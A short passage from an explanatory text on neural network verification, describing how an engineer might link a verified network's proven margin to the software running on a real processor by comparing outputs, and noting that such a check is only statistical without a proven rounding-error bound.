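The file would still need an argument that links the proof to the device. The engineer could run the final software on the real processor for thousands of inputs and compare its outputs with those of the verified network. If the outputs never differ by more than 0.0001 and the verifier has proven the property with a margin of 0.01, rounding is very unlikely to matter. Unless the engineer also proves a limit on the rounding error, this conclusion is statistical, because the comparison covers only the inputs tried.
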